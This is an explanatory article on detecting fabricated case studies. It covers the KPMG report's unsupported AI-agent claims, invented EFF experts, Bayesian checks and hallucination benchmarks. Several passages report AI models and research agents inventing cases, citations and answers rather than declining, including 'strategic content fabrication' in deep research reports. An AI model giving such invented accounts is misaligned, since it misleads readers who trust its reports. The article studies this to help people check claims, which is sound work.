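Every organisation in the KPMG cases discussed here exists, so the cases all pass this step. A model with a search engine can easily pass it by naming a real organisation.

News-USA Today, a website that describes itself as an independent news publisher, failed this check repeatedly. In the spring of 2026 it quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. EFF has no staff named Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez or Mikko Kopponen. EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. On 9 June, after those attempts, the site published a story quoting EFF's executive director, "Jared Cohen", who doesn't exist either. EFF's Josh Richman describes this in a post republished among Techdirt's *Hallucinations stories*. He suspects the site used AI but says it may have invented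 the people without it.

Many real people must be called Sarah Chen, so finding one online doesn't show that a Sarah Chen works for EFF, as the case study claims. EFF can confirm or deny that in a single email.

### When an empty search counts as evidence

Often a search simply finds nothing. How much that matters depends on how likely the search was to find a genuine case, and Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact:

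odds that the case is genuine after an empty search = odds before × P(no trace | genuine) ÷ P(no trace | invented)

An invented event leaves no records of its own, so P(no trace | invented) is close to 1. How much a failed search counts against a story therefore depends mostly on P(no trace | genuine), the chance that the search would miss a real case. Suppose a checker starts with odds of 3 to 1 (75%) that a story is genuine. The stories and numbers below are made up.

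| Story | Chance that the search misses it if genuine | Odds after an empty search | Probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| An infection closed every hospital in Vienna for a week in 2019 | 1% | 0.03 to 1 | 2.9% |
| A named clinic with a website moved its gel dispensers | 50% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| An unnamed clinic moved its gel dispensers | 98% | 2.94 to 1 | 74.6% |

Newspapers, the city government and thousands of patients would have left records of the Vienna closure, so finding none nearly refutes it. For the unnamed clinic, finding nothing changes the checker's estimate by less than half a percentage point, which leaves it where her trust in the writer had already put it. If she had started at odds of 1 to 3 because she had caught the same writer inventing other cases, she would still be at about 1 to 3.

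The chance of missing a genuine case also depends on where she looks. Someone who searches only in English may easily miss what a Japanese railway has announced in Japanese. A second search helps only if it covers different records. If two independent searches would each miss half of the genuine cases, together they would miss a quarter. If the second search also found nothing, the probability that the named clinic's case is genuine would fall from 60% to 43%.

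### Weak warning signs

A story can look suspicious before anyone searches for it if the figures are round, one simple remedy solves the whole problem, or the expert has a name like Sarah Chen, which chatbots seem to use often for imaginary professionals. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 60% of invented cases and 40% of genuine ones report a round percentage. A round figure would then lower the odds that a case is genuine from 3:1 to 2:1. That is enough to justify a search, but not to conclude that the case is invented.

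The signs of fabrication are weak evidence because genuine case studies share them. People round their figures, and companies publicise their tidy successes and keep quiet about the rest. The signs also tend to occur together in ordinary marketing copy, so a checker who treats each one as independent evidence will become too confident that a case study is fabricated.

A stock name may be stronger evidence of fabrication than a round number, but checking for stock names would have missed Mikko Kopponen, who was also invented. Some real people are named Sarah Chen, so a stock name doesn't prove that a person is fictional.

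KPMG's prose was no better as a guide to whether a case study was true. Its Nike case study ends with a "dynamic, self-learning ecosystem", which sounds at least as hollow as anything in the Verbund one, yet GPTZero found that the source supported it. GPTZero's AI detector rated the Verbund and JR East case studies as probably AI-generated. That is evidence about who wrote them, but only indirect evidence about whether they are true, since both models and people can describe real events or invent them.

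### Following the endnotes

A story that appears in ten articles may have only one source, so the checker should trace it to the earliest account. Trade publications had repeated some of KPMG's claims by the time of the audit, and a hurried checker could have mistaken the copies for confirmation.

KPMG's endnotes made the sources hard to trace because they have no web addresses, and GPTZero judged 40 of the 45 titles to be fake, mostly loose paraphrases of real ones. Some of the wrong titles suit KPMG's argument better than the real ones do, so they would have reassured an editor who read the endnotes without opening the sources. The endnote for JR East, which runs railways in and around Tokyo, gives the title "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications". (Mobility as a service, or MaaS, means planning and paying for different kinds of transport in one place.) The page it seems to refer to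 is headed "Japanese railway company JR East joins MaaS Alliance" and contains nothing about AI.

**Verbund.** The endnote for Verbund leads to a press release in which VERBUND announces an investment in Qurrent, a Swedish startup. Qurrent's platform uses AI to control equipment such as solar panels and batteries in real time and to trade their power on electricity markets. KPMG's story probably began here, but the details differ at almost every point:

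- The release describes AI and real-time optimisation, but no AI agents or weather forecasts. The platform is also Qurrent's and not Verbund's.
- It covers solar panels and batteries but not hydro, and gives no sign that Verbund runs its own power stations this way.
- Qurrent serves commercial and industrial customers. There are no households, smart appliances or electric cars in the release.
- The platform does optimise energy automatically, but for those businesses.

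A wrong citation doesn't prove that a claim is wrong, so the checker should look for other sources before rejecting the story. Verbund sells households solar systems that they can combine with a battery and a car charger, and advertises "smart energy management" (VERBUND, 2025). It had earlier invested €1.56 million in Reduxi, whose controller analyses a home's electricity use and tries to optimise it (VERBUND, 2024). KPMG cited neither source. An editor could use them to rewrite the claim about households, but she would have to remove the smart appliances and say that Verbund was buying only about 11% of Reduxi, and she would still have no source for the claim about AI agents.

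KPMG wrote that JR East's mobility-as-a-service (MaaS) platform uses AI agents to recommend travel modes, predict disruptions and suggest experiences. The cited page, from an industry body called the MaaS Alliance, reports that JR East has joined and is planning a platform for travel information, purchases and fares. The page is undated, but JR East's own announcement, *MaaS Alliance への加盟について*, is from 7 November 2019. Neither the page nor the announcement mentions AI.

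Later documents come closer. Slides by JR East (2021) show the MaaS services in operation, and JR East (2025) announced a trial of an AI trip planner. Two announcements from June 2025 concern AI for railway staff. JR East's *信号通信設備に「鉄道版生成 AI」を活用し輸送のさらなる安定性向上を実現します* (2025) is about signal faults, and Hitachi's *日立、JR 東日本における輸送の安定性向上に向け、鉄道運行管理システムにて初めて AI エージェントを活用する共同検証に合意* (2025) is about the system that controls trains around Tokyo.

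| KPMG's claim | Cited 2019 page | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A platform joins transport with retail and entertainment | A plan for information, purchases and fares | Largely true by 2021, when the services linked route search with tickets, shops, hotels and sightseeing |
| AI recommends travel modes | Nothing | Partly true of the trial trip planner, which proposes routes and itineraries |
| AI predicts service disruptions | Nothing | No match. After a signal fault, AI is meant to show staff the likely cause and the expected repair time |
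| AI suggests experiences | Nothing | True of the trial, which suggests sights, restaurants and activities |
| AI agents in the MaaS platform do all this | Nothing | No match. Hitachi and JR East planned to test AI agents that help traffic controllers diagnose faults |

The claim that joins the parts of KPMG's story together still has no support, so the problem is more than a wrong endnote. The trip planner was a trial aimed mainly at foreign visitors, whereas KPMG described a service that transforms commuting. The AI agents were for controllers, and passengers would never interact with them. A company as large as JR East also has so many AI projects that almost any guess about it will partly match one of them.

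Sometimes a source uses the same words as the case study but means something different by them. KPMG wrote that KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, uses agents to resolve faults autonomously. GPTZero opened the source and found that the agents were human.

### Dates and feasibility

The 2019 page is too old to be evidence for KPMG's claims about JR East. GPTZero treats the date as nearly decisive against the claims themselves, arguing that they are probably fabricated because nobody could buy agentic AI in 2019. The date would refute a claim that JR East used AI agents in 2019, but KPMG was describing 2025, when the AI trip planner was already on trial.

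Dates can also show that a claim is outdated rather than invented. KPMG said Doctolib, a European service for booking medical appointments, had over 80 million users and over 300,000 healthcare professionals. According to GPTZero, Doctolib now claims 90 million and 500,000, and KPMG's figures seem to come from 2022. KPMG also described an app called "Assistant SNCF" that the French railway had replaced around the same time. Both descriptions were once accurate, unlike the claim about AI agents at Verbund.

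The dates raise doubts about the Verbund case but don't settle it. KPMG's endnote dates the Qurrent press release to July 2025, and KPMG published in October. Three months is very little time to turn a startup's industrial software into a service for Austrian households.

A checker can catch other impossible claims with simple arithmetic, without looking up the organization involved. For example, a 200-bed hospital that prevented 40,000 infections in a year would have prevented 200 per bed, or more than one every two days in each bed. But passing this check shows only that a story could have happened, and any fluent writer, human or AI, can invent a plausible story.

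### Asking the organisation

The Financial Times took KPMG's claims to some of the organisations named in them. Its article, republished by Swissinfo as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, includes four replies:

- UBS said it was "factually incorrect" that it used AI agents across investment advice, risk management and compliance, on a platform developed with Microsoft.
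- Swiss Federal Railways said it was "not accurate" that its AI agents help passengers plan, book and optimise journeys.
- Transport for London called the claim that it uses AI agents to manage congestion and coordinate transport "misleading".
- NHS Greater Manchester said that KPMG's claim about AI agents that predict readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals "doesn't really align" with the press release behind it, which was about an AI tool for lung cancer.

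Some of these replies are stronger evidence than others. UBS rejected several assertions at once, so a reader can't tell whether the part about Microsoft was wrong too. A claim called "misleading" may still be partly true. The NHS spokesperson spoke about the press release but didn't say what the hospitals do. A checker will learn more by sending a list of the individual claims and asking for a yes or no to each.

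She should also consider what the organisation would like to be true. In the Australian affair, Deloitte and KPMG denied accusations, but a guilty firm might also have done so, and records of who had audited whom were better evidence. KPMG's stories about AI, by contrast, were flattering. A bank has little reason to deny being ahead of its rivals, so UBS's denial is fairly convincing. A press office has more reason to confirm a flattering story, so she should ask a follow-up question if it does.

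If a press office doesn't reply to a reader's question about a case study, that is very weak evidence of fabrication, since press offices ignore many emails. Any contact details in the text may also be made up, so the reader should find them independently. If the case is anonymous, the reader can only ask the author.

Neither GPTZero nor the Financial Times reports a reply from Verbund or JR East, so this step is still open for both.

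### Recording a verdict

For each claim, a useful record has separate entries for whether the cited source supports it and whether it is true. It also lists the places the checker looked, the languages she searched in, the date and the people she asked, so that someone else can continue the check.

For Verbund, the record might read "The claim about AI agents is unsupported and was probably fabricated by altering details of a real investment. The company has not yet been asked." A fair entry for JR East would be "The platform is real and some similar AI projects exist, but the central claim is unsupported." The claims that UBS and Swiss Federal Railways denied can be recorded as "false".

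An editor can reject the Verbund story without knowing how it came about. GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for companies using agentic AI and that the tool produced the examples, partly because the titles are consistently paraphrased, which a person would be unlikely to do 40 times. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the system and the extent of AI involvement remain unconfirmed. In the Swissinfo version, KPMG said that it had removed the report from websites while it investigated, and that it expects its people to check AI-generated content against independent sources. It did not say which cases were wrong, or that a model had written them.

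### Counting the whole report

GPTZero published two tables about the 45 endnotes. One rates the citation itself as real, doubtful, hallucinated or too vague to trace. The other rates whether the best matching source supports what KPMG wrote. Combining them gives these counts:

| Rating of the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
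| Exists | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Unable to determine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 14 | 12 |

GPTZero could decide 33 of the 45 cases, and 14 of those (42%) had no support in the source. The unsupported share of the whole report would be 31% (14 in 45) if all 12 undetermined cases turned out to have support, and 58% (26 in 45) if none did. The vaguest endnotes may well belong to the weakest stories, so there is no good reason to assume that the undetermined cases resemble the other 33. GPTZero wrote that around half of the claims seemed fake or misattributed, which is about right if the partly supported cases count too (21 in 45, or 47%).

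The quality of a citation was a poor guide to whether its source supported the claim. Six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations led to a source that fully supported KPMG's claim, while only one of the five good ones did. The numbers are small, but they show that an editor can't check a case study by checking the form of its endnote. GPTZero also defines hallucinated citations broadly, so a paraphrased title can be enough for a citation to count as one. The company acknowledges that its tool flags any citation it can't verify online, and so raises false alarms more often than it misses bad citations.

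Eleven of the 14 unsupported cases failed because they described AI agents that were missing from the source, were actually human, or were not yet on the market. This looks much like the earlier example of the hospital whose lights became bells. KPMG was writing about agentic AI, and agents appeared in cases whose sources had none.

Some of the labels are debatable. GPTZero marked Sun Life Philippines as unsupported because the source didn't directly mention agentic AI, but KPMG's paragraph doesn't mention agents either, only an "AI-Powered" system for assessing insurance applications. It marked Hepsiburada, a Turkish online shop, as unsupported because the endnote seems to come two paragraphs late, which could be a layout error. Without those two, 12 of the 33 decidable cases (36%) would be unsupported. GPTZero also marked Mercedes-Benz down to partial support because a human researcher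 would be unlikely to choose so poor a source, but that concerns the source's quality rather than its contents.

The four organisations that replied to the Financial Times all appear in the 14 unsupported cases, and none of them defended what KPMG had written. Their replies give some reason to trust GPTZero's harsher labels, despite its commercial interest. The 12 cases it marked as supported have had no similar check. Several of them rest on announcements by the companies concerned or their partners, and companies can exaggerate their own use of AI.

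## How to measure how often models invent cases

GPTZero found no support for 14 of the 33 cases in KPMG's report that it could decide, but that is one report, and nobody picked it at random. Measuring how often a model invents cases requires a fair sample of its explainers and a rule for what to count. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmarks described here count wrong answers, unsupported claims or faulty reports, but none counts fabricated case studies. Their scoring rules are still relevant because anyone designing a direct test would have to make many of the same choices.

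### Short questions with one right answer

The simplest benchmarks ask for a single fact and don't let the model search the web. SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers selected and corrected from the older SimpleQA, works this way. Its main score rewards a model both for knowing many answers and for being right when it tries:

F1 = 2 × right answers ÷ (questions asked + questions attempted)

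A model that attempts 800 of the 1,000 questions and gets 600 right scores 1,200 ÷ 1,800, or 67%. Declining to answer lowers the score less than it would under plain accuracy, but guessing is still often the better choice. Each extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator whether or not the answer is right, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For this model, that means any guess with more than a 33% chance of being right.

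Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set a stricter rule. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and a second model grades each answer as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The main score is:

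Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer now loses as many points as a right one gains, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

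This rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to those instead of declining or giving a partial answer. People can easily misread it as the share of all answers that are wrong. A model can have a very low rate even if it answers few questions correctly. In standings from before October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small probably achieved this by declining almost every question it couldn't answer correctly, which would avoid false answers but give little help to somebody who wants an example.

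### Long answers split into claims

Explainers are long, so benchmarks for long answers come closer. FActScore, from 2023, asks models for biographies, splits each one into atomic claims and checks the claims against Wikipedia. It reports factual precision:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model can reach 100% by writing a single safe sentence. LongFact, a set of prompts that Google researchers published in 2024, therefore comes with a score that also rewards length. The researchers choose a number K of supported claims that a good answer should contain, and calculate:

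recall@K = supported claims ÷ K, or 1 if that is smaller

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K ÷ (precision + recall@K)

SAFE, a program from 2024, uses a language model to split an answer into claims, run five Google searches for each and decide whether the results support it. If no claim has support, the answer's F1@K is 0. VeriScore, also from 2024, uses the same formula but tries to extract only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions, advice and hypotheticals.

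Here is a made-up passage to score:

> People carry bacteria on their hands. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at Vienna's General Hospital wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and deaths on the maternity ward fell. Many hospitals now use alcohol gel, which kills most bacteria. In 2018 a mid-sized hospital fitted a bell to every gel dispenser. Staff used 40% more gel, and wound infections halved.

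It contains nine atomic claims. Six have support: hands carry bacteria, Semmelweis worked in Vienna in 1847, he introduced the handwashing, deaths fell, hospitals use gel, and gel kills bacteria. The other three (the bells, the extra gel and the fall in infections) belong to the invented case. Nobody can confirm or refute them, because the hospital has no name. With K set to 10, the score depends on what the checker does with those three:

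| Treatment of the three unverifiable claims | Precision | Recall@10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsupported | 6/9 = 67% | 60% | 63% |
| Leave them out | 6/6 = 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Accept them, because a search finds a similar story | 9/9 = 100% | 90% | 95% |

Leaving out the three claims gives the passage the same score as if the model had never mentioned the hospital. Counting them as unsupported catches fabrication better, but it also penalises a writer who tells a true story about a hospital she has promised not to name. FActScore would count them as unsupported, since Wikipedia doesn't describe such a hospital. VeriScore's result would depend on whether its extraction step classifies a claim about "a mid-sized hospital" as verifiable.

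Even the strict rule understates the problem in a longer text. If the model adds 21 true sentences about germs, each with one claim, precision rises from 67% to 90%, but the invented hospital is still there. Someone who counted case studies instead would find two, Semmelweis and the bells, and would report that half were fabricated, however many true sentences the model added.

### Citations that don't support the claim

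Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, criticise SAFE because it reads only the snippets that a search engine shows. A true detail in a footnote can look unsupported, and a vague snippet can seem to confirm something false. Their own benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every prompt tells the model under test to cite its sources. A judging program then fetches the cited pages and PDFs and reads the relevant passages. Outside programming, the score is:

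hallucination rate = hallucinated claims ÷ claims extracted and verifiable

A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support the claim. In the paper's example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but described its questions as time-sensitive, when SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. KPMG's account of Verbund contained a similar error.

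Two human annotators checked whether the source supported each of more than 120 claims from ten answers. The program agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The annotators agreed with each other only 92.5% of the time.

Follow-up questions matter too, because error rates rose from turn to turn in the three subjects with citations, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. A reader who asks a chatbot for more about an invented hospital may therefore get further details instead of a correction, though the finding is about references, not case studies.

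HalluHard would miss some invented cases because it extracts only claims that come with a reference. An invented hospital with no citation, for example, would not be counted.

### Questions whose answer isn't there

Some benchmarks give a model a set of documents and ask about something the documents don't contain. The right response is to say that the information isn't there. A model is in a similar position when it has searched for a hospital with bells on its dispensers and found none.

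*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by using documents whose facts are known in advance. A program fills a database with made-up people, organisations and facts, then writes documents from it with fixed templates. Some questions ask about entities that appear nowhere in the database, so any specific answer must be invented. Others ask about a detail that a particular document leaves out.

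He tested 35 models whose developers publish the weights. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, even at its most favourable setting. The leading group invented answers to about 5–7%, and the median model to about 25%. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models he tested invented answers to at least 10%, and the rate for one of them, GLM 4.6, rose from 7% to about 70%.

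Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer. An editor who tests a research tool only on questions with answers would miss the invented answers.

None of the 35 was a leading commercial model. A smaller test from August 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, includes some and reports much better results. Each of its 204 questions asks about a metric that a long document doesn't contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, avoided inventing evidence every time, GPT-5.5 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Even a perfect score on 204 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%.

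### When the model picks its own example

In nearly all these tests, the question names a paper, a person or a metric, and the model answers or declines. A model writing an explainer can usually choose which case to use, and that choice affects how often it makes mistakes.

A benchmark that asks about published hospital trials at random doesn't measure how often a model invents cases in its own writing. Suppose two models can each accurately describe 60% of the trials, and so get the same score. When one needs an example, it always uses a trial it can describe accurately. The other uses whatever example would best fit the paragraph and makes up any details it lacks. The first might never invent a case, while the second might do so constantly.

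For explainers with at most one case each, the quantity a reader cares about is:

share of explainers with a fabricated case = share that contain a case × share of those cases that are fabricated

A test with fixed questions doesn't directly measure either factor. It may overestimate the second, because a model that picks its own cases can stick to famous ones such as Semmelweis. It may also underestimate the second, because an unfamiliar name in a fixed question can make the model more cautious, and a model that picks its own cases gets no such warning. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers and about invented ones. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and tended to guess when it was real but obscure.

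Some of HalluHard's programming questions let the model choose which examples to name. One asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular job, with no guarantee that five exist. The judge can check whether each library exists. Asking for hospitals instead of libraries would test whether models invent cases, but the answers would take much more work to mark.

### Scores for recent models

Models have improved quickly on the short questions. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, the best of the 36 models tested, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on the revised set in early November with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models take this test without web search.

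Those scores hide a large difference in behaviour. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the published figures are enough to work out the rest:

| Model | Index | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model in the test. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time, while Gemini 4 Carbon nearly always declined or gave a partial answer. The table doesn't show which model would invent fewer cases. Fable has more real cases to draw on, and Gemini seems better at declining when it has none, but short questions can't show whether it would also do so in the middle of writing an explainer.

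Anthropic describes hallucination in general as "markedly improved" in its Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6.

HalluHard reports hallucination rates for the same models with and without web search, though the models date from late 2025. Search cut the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus did slightly worse on programming.

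The questions about research papers show what search does and doesn't repair:

| Model | Wrong reference, no search | Wrong reference, search | Source doesn't support claim, no search | Source doesn't support claim, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

With search, both models nearly always cited papers that exist, but GPT-5.2 still made unsupported claims about the papers it cited about half the time. This fits the suspicion that retrieval leads models to tell false stories about real hospitals instead of inventing hospitals, although the test covered claims about papers, not case studies.

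Older results show a similar pattern. On a Google benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on a separate set where it could search, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. These scores are now a year old and are a poor guide to the error rates of current models.

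### Invented content in research reports

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations, which makes their output much more like an explainer than a short answer is. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who work with the phone maker OPPO, studied what goes wrong in about 1,000 of these reports. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), they describe 14 kinds of failure and the share of all failures that each accounts for:

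| Stage | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.14% | Shallow analysis 11.09%, misunderstood request 10.55%, rigid plan 5.60%, narrow analysis 0.90% |
| Retrieval | 33.10% | Too little outside information 16.30%, no verification 8.72%, poor integration of sources 2.91%, poor presentation of evidence 2.91%, poor use of information found 2.26% |
| Generation | 38.76% | Strategic content fabrication 18.95%, wrong style or format 10.73%, lack of rigour 4.31%, padding 2.51%, poor structure 2.26% |

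Strategic content fabrication was the largest of the 14 categories, at 18.95%. Its definition covers plausible but unfounded "methods, data, or case narratives" that imitate scholarly rigour, so it includes invented case studies. But the study doesn't report how many of the fabrications were cases and how many were statistics or methods.

The figure is also a share of failures, not of reports. If the 1,000 reports had 3,000 failures, 18.95% would be about 570 fabrications. If they had 500 failures, it would be about 95. So the same percentage could mean that more than half of the reports contained a fabrication or that fewer than a tenth did.

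Other numbers in the paper narrow this down a little. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent 100 tasks and turned its number of errors at each stage, E, into a score:

score = 100 × cos(E ÷ 100 × 90°)

Reversing the formula converts each score back into an error count. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 89.80 for generation, which corresponds to 29 errors in 100 tasks. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had 71 errors and Kimi K2 had 87. These counts include padding and bad formatting as well as fabrication, so if the labels are right, at most 29 of Gemini's 100 reports contain fabricated content. Kimi K2's upper limit of 87 is too high to be informative.

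The labels depended heavily on AI. Five language models from different companies read the agents' work alongside an AI-written failure analysis of each report and proposed names for what had gone wrong. Software and further rounds of AI coding merged similar names until 51 remained. Human experts then worked with the models to group these into the 14 categories. Over three rounds, three experts separately labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records and spent about five hours discussing their disagreements.

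To test the finished scheme, four experts labelled the output of two agents, and the researchers compared their labels with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha averaged 0.82 and 0.85 for the two agents and was higher for generation failures, at about 0.9. That is good agreement, but it was for the three broad stages, and the paper gives no separate figure for fabrication.

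In one of the AI-written analyses, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a real plugin for a fabrication. An agent had described "Obsidian Bases" as an official plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, and Gemini listed this among the agent's fabrications, stating that no core plugin of that name existed. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) announced Bases as a new core plugin on 18 August 2025. Gemini probably had no information about Bases and therefore classed it as invented. One example doesn't show how often such errors happened, but they would tend to inflate the fabrication count, especially for recent events.

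The study's category of fabrication also seems to mix refuted claims with ones that nobody can check. Asked to compare three famous investors, Kimi K2 wrote that the family fund of one of them, Duan Yongping, had an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023, and that he had built a $60 million stake in Apple within six weeks. Zhang and colleagues call such details "unverifiable or even evidently fabricated". They are very probably right to be suspicious, since private investors rarely publish audited returns, but they didn't show that the claims were false.

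*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 reports from each of two agents for "synthesis hallucination", in which an agent with too little evidence fills the gap with material its sources don't support. It occurred in 25 reports by Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, and in 80 by Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash.

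The gap is far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear because the two agents differed in both their software and their underlying model. GPT-5 also judged reports that GPT-5 had written, and its judgments of them may have been lenient. The hallucination category is also broader than fabrication, since an agent that correctly told the Semmelweis story from memory without a source could count as hallucinating.

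### A direct test

To test directly how often models invent case studies, a researcher could collect a few hundred real questions, some on well-documented subjects and some on obscure ones, and give a model three versions of each. The first asks only for an explanation, the second also asks for a real example, and the third asks for a real example from a narrow setting, such as a mid-sized hospital. If models invent more when the request is narrower, the third version should produce the most invented cases. The researcher should run every prompt with and without web search, and leave out any warning about made-up examples because it might change the model's behaviour.

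For each version, she would collect explainers until 200 contained a case study, then pick one case at random from each of those 200. She should also record how many explainers had no case. If the model wrote 400 explainers to produce 200 with one case each, and a fifth of those cases were fabricated, then a tenth of its explainers contained a fabricated case.

Taking 200 cases from fewer explainers would be cheaper but less informative, because cases in the same text tend to share sources and mistakes. If each explainer supplies m cases and ρ is the correlation between them, then:

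effective sample = cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Five cases from each of 40 explainers, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth only about 91 independent ones.

Checkers would examine each case by hand and choose one verdict:

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Genuine | Evidence supports every central fact, though a date or a minor figure may be slightly wrong |
| Fabricated, real party | The person or organisation exists, but a central fact is false, or is missing from records that would almost certainly contain it |
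| Fabricated, invented party | The person or organisation doesn't exist |
| Repeated falsehood | The story is false, but an earlier source already told it |
| Unverifiable | The search could easily have missed a genuine case |

The "repeated falsehood" verdict separates cases the model invented from cases other people invented. The 200 cases should not include any that the text openly presents as hypothetical.

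Two people should check every case without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing which model wrote it. HalluHard's annotators took around ten hours to check about 120 claims, so 200 cases with five claims each would take roughly 80 hours at the same pace. An AI checker could gather evidence, but given the Obsidian mistake, a person should confirm every verdict of fabrication and a random sample of the other verdicts.

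Suppose the two checkers agree on 170 of the 200 cases, or 85%. If each calls half of the cases genuine, 30% unverifiable and 20% fabricated, they would agree on 38% by chance (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Alpha is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.76. Researchers often aim for at least 0.80, so the checkers should discuss where they differed, tighten the definitions and try again on new cases.

Suppose they finally settle on 100 genuine cases, 40 fabricated and 60 unverifiable. The fabrication rate is 20% if all the unverifiable cases are genuine and 50% if none are. Each of those figures also has a margin of error because the sample is small. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is:

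(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 15% to 26% for 40 cases out of 200, and from 43% to 57% for 100 out of 200. The unverifiable cases therefore create much more uncertainty than the sample size does. Checking 800 cases instead of 200 would halve the margins but would not narrow the gap between 20% and 50%.

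Mixing in some cases the researcher already knows are genuine would narrow that gap. If the checkers can confirm only 80% of these, they probably miss a fifth of the model's genuine cases too. The 100 they confirmed would then imply about 125 genuine cases, so 25 of the 60 unverifiable ones would be real and the estimated fabrication rate would be 75 in 200, or 37.5%. This works only if the known cases are as hard to trace as the model's genuine ones. She should make separate estimates for named and anonymous cases, and for anonymous ones she may have to report the whole range.

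A sample of 200 cases per model is enough to show whether fabrication is rare or common, but barely enough to detect a moderate difference between two models. If one model fabricates 20% of its cases and another 30%, and every case can be clearly classified as real or fabricated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points.

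## How readers judge invented cases

Adding a detail to a story can lower the probability that the whole story is true, but can never raise it. A hospital can't have fitted bells to its gel dispensers in 2018 without having fitted bells to its gel dispensers. The dated claim can therefore go wrong in every way that the undated one can, and it can also have the wrong year. Statisticians call this the conjunction rule:

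P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

This made-up case has five details: "In 2018 a hospital in Leeds fitted a bell to every gel dispenser. Staff used 40% more gel, and wound infections halved." A reader could estimate how likely each detail is to be right, assuming the earlier ones are. Multiplying her estimates for the first few details gives her probability that the story is right up to that point.

| Detail | Chance that it is right, given the earlier ones | Probability of the story so far |
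|---|---|---|
| A hospital fitted bells to its dispensers | 80% | 80% |
| It was in Leeds | 95% | 76% |
| It was in 2018 | 90% | 68% |
| Staff used 40% more gel | 75% | 51% |
| Wound infections halved | 60% | 31% |

A reader can think that each of five details in a hospital case is more likely right than wrong, even when the odds are more than 2 to 1 that at least one of them is wrong. Her confidence would fall much less between one detail and all five if she knew that the writer was working from the hospital's own report, because four correct details would then make the fifth almost certain.

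### Why a longer story can seem more likely

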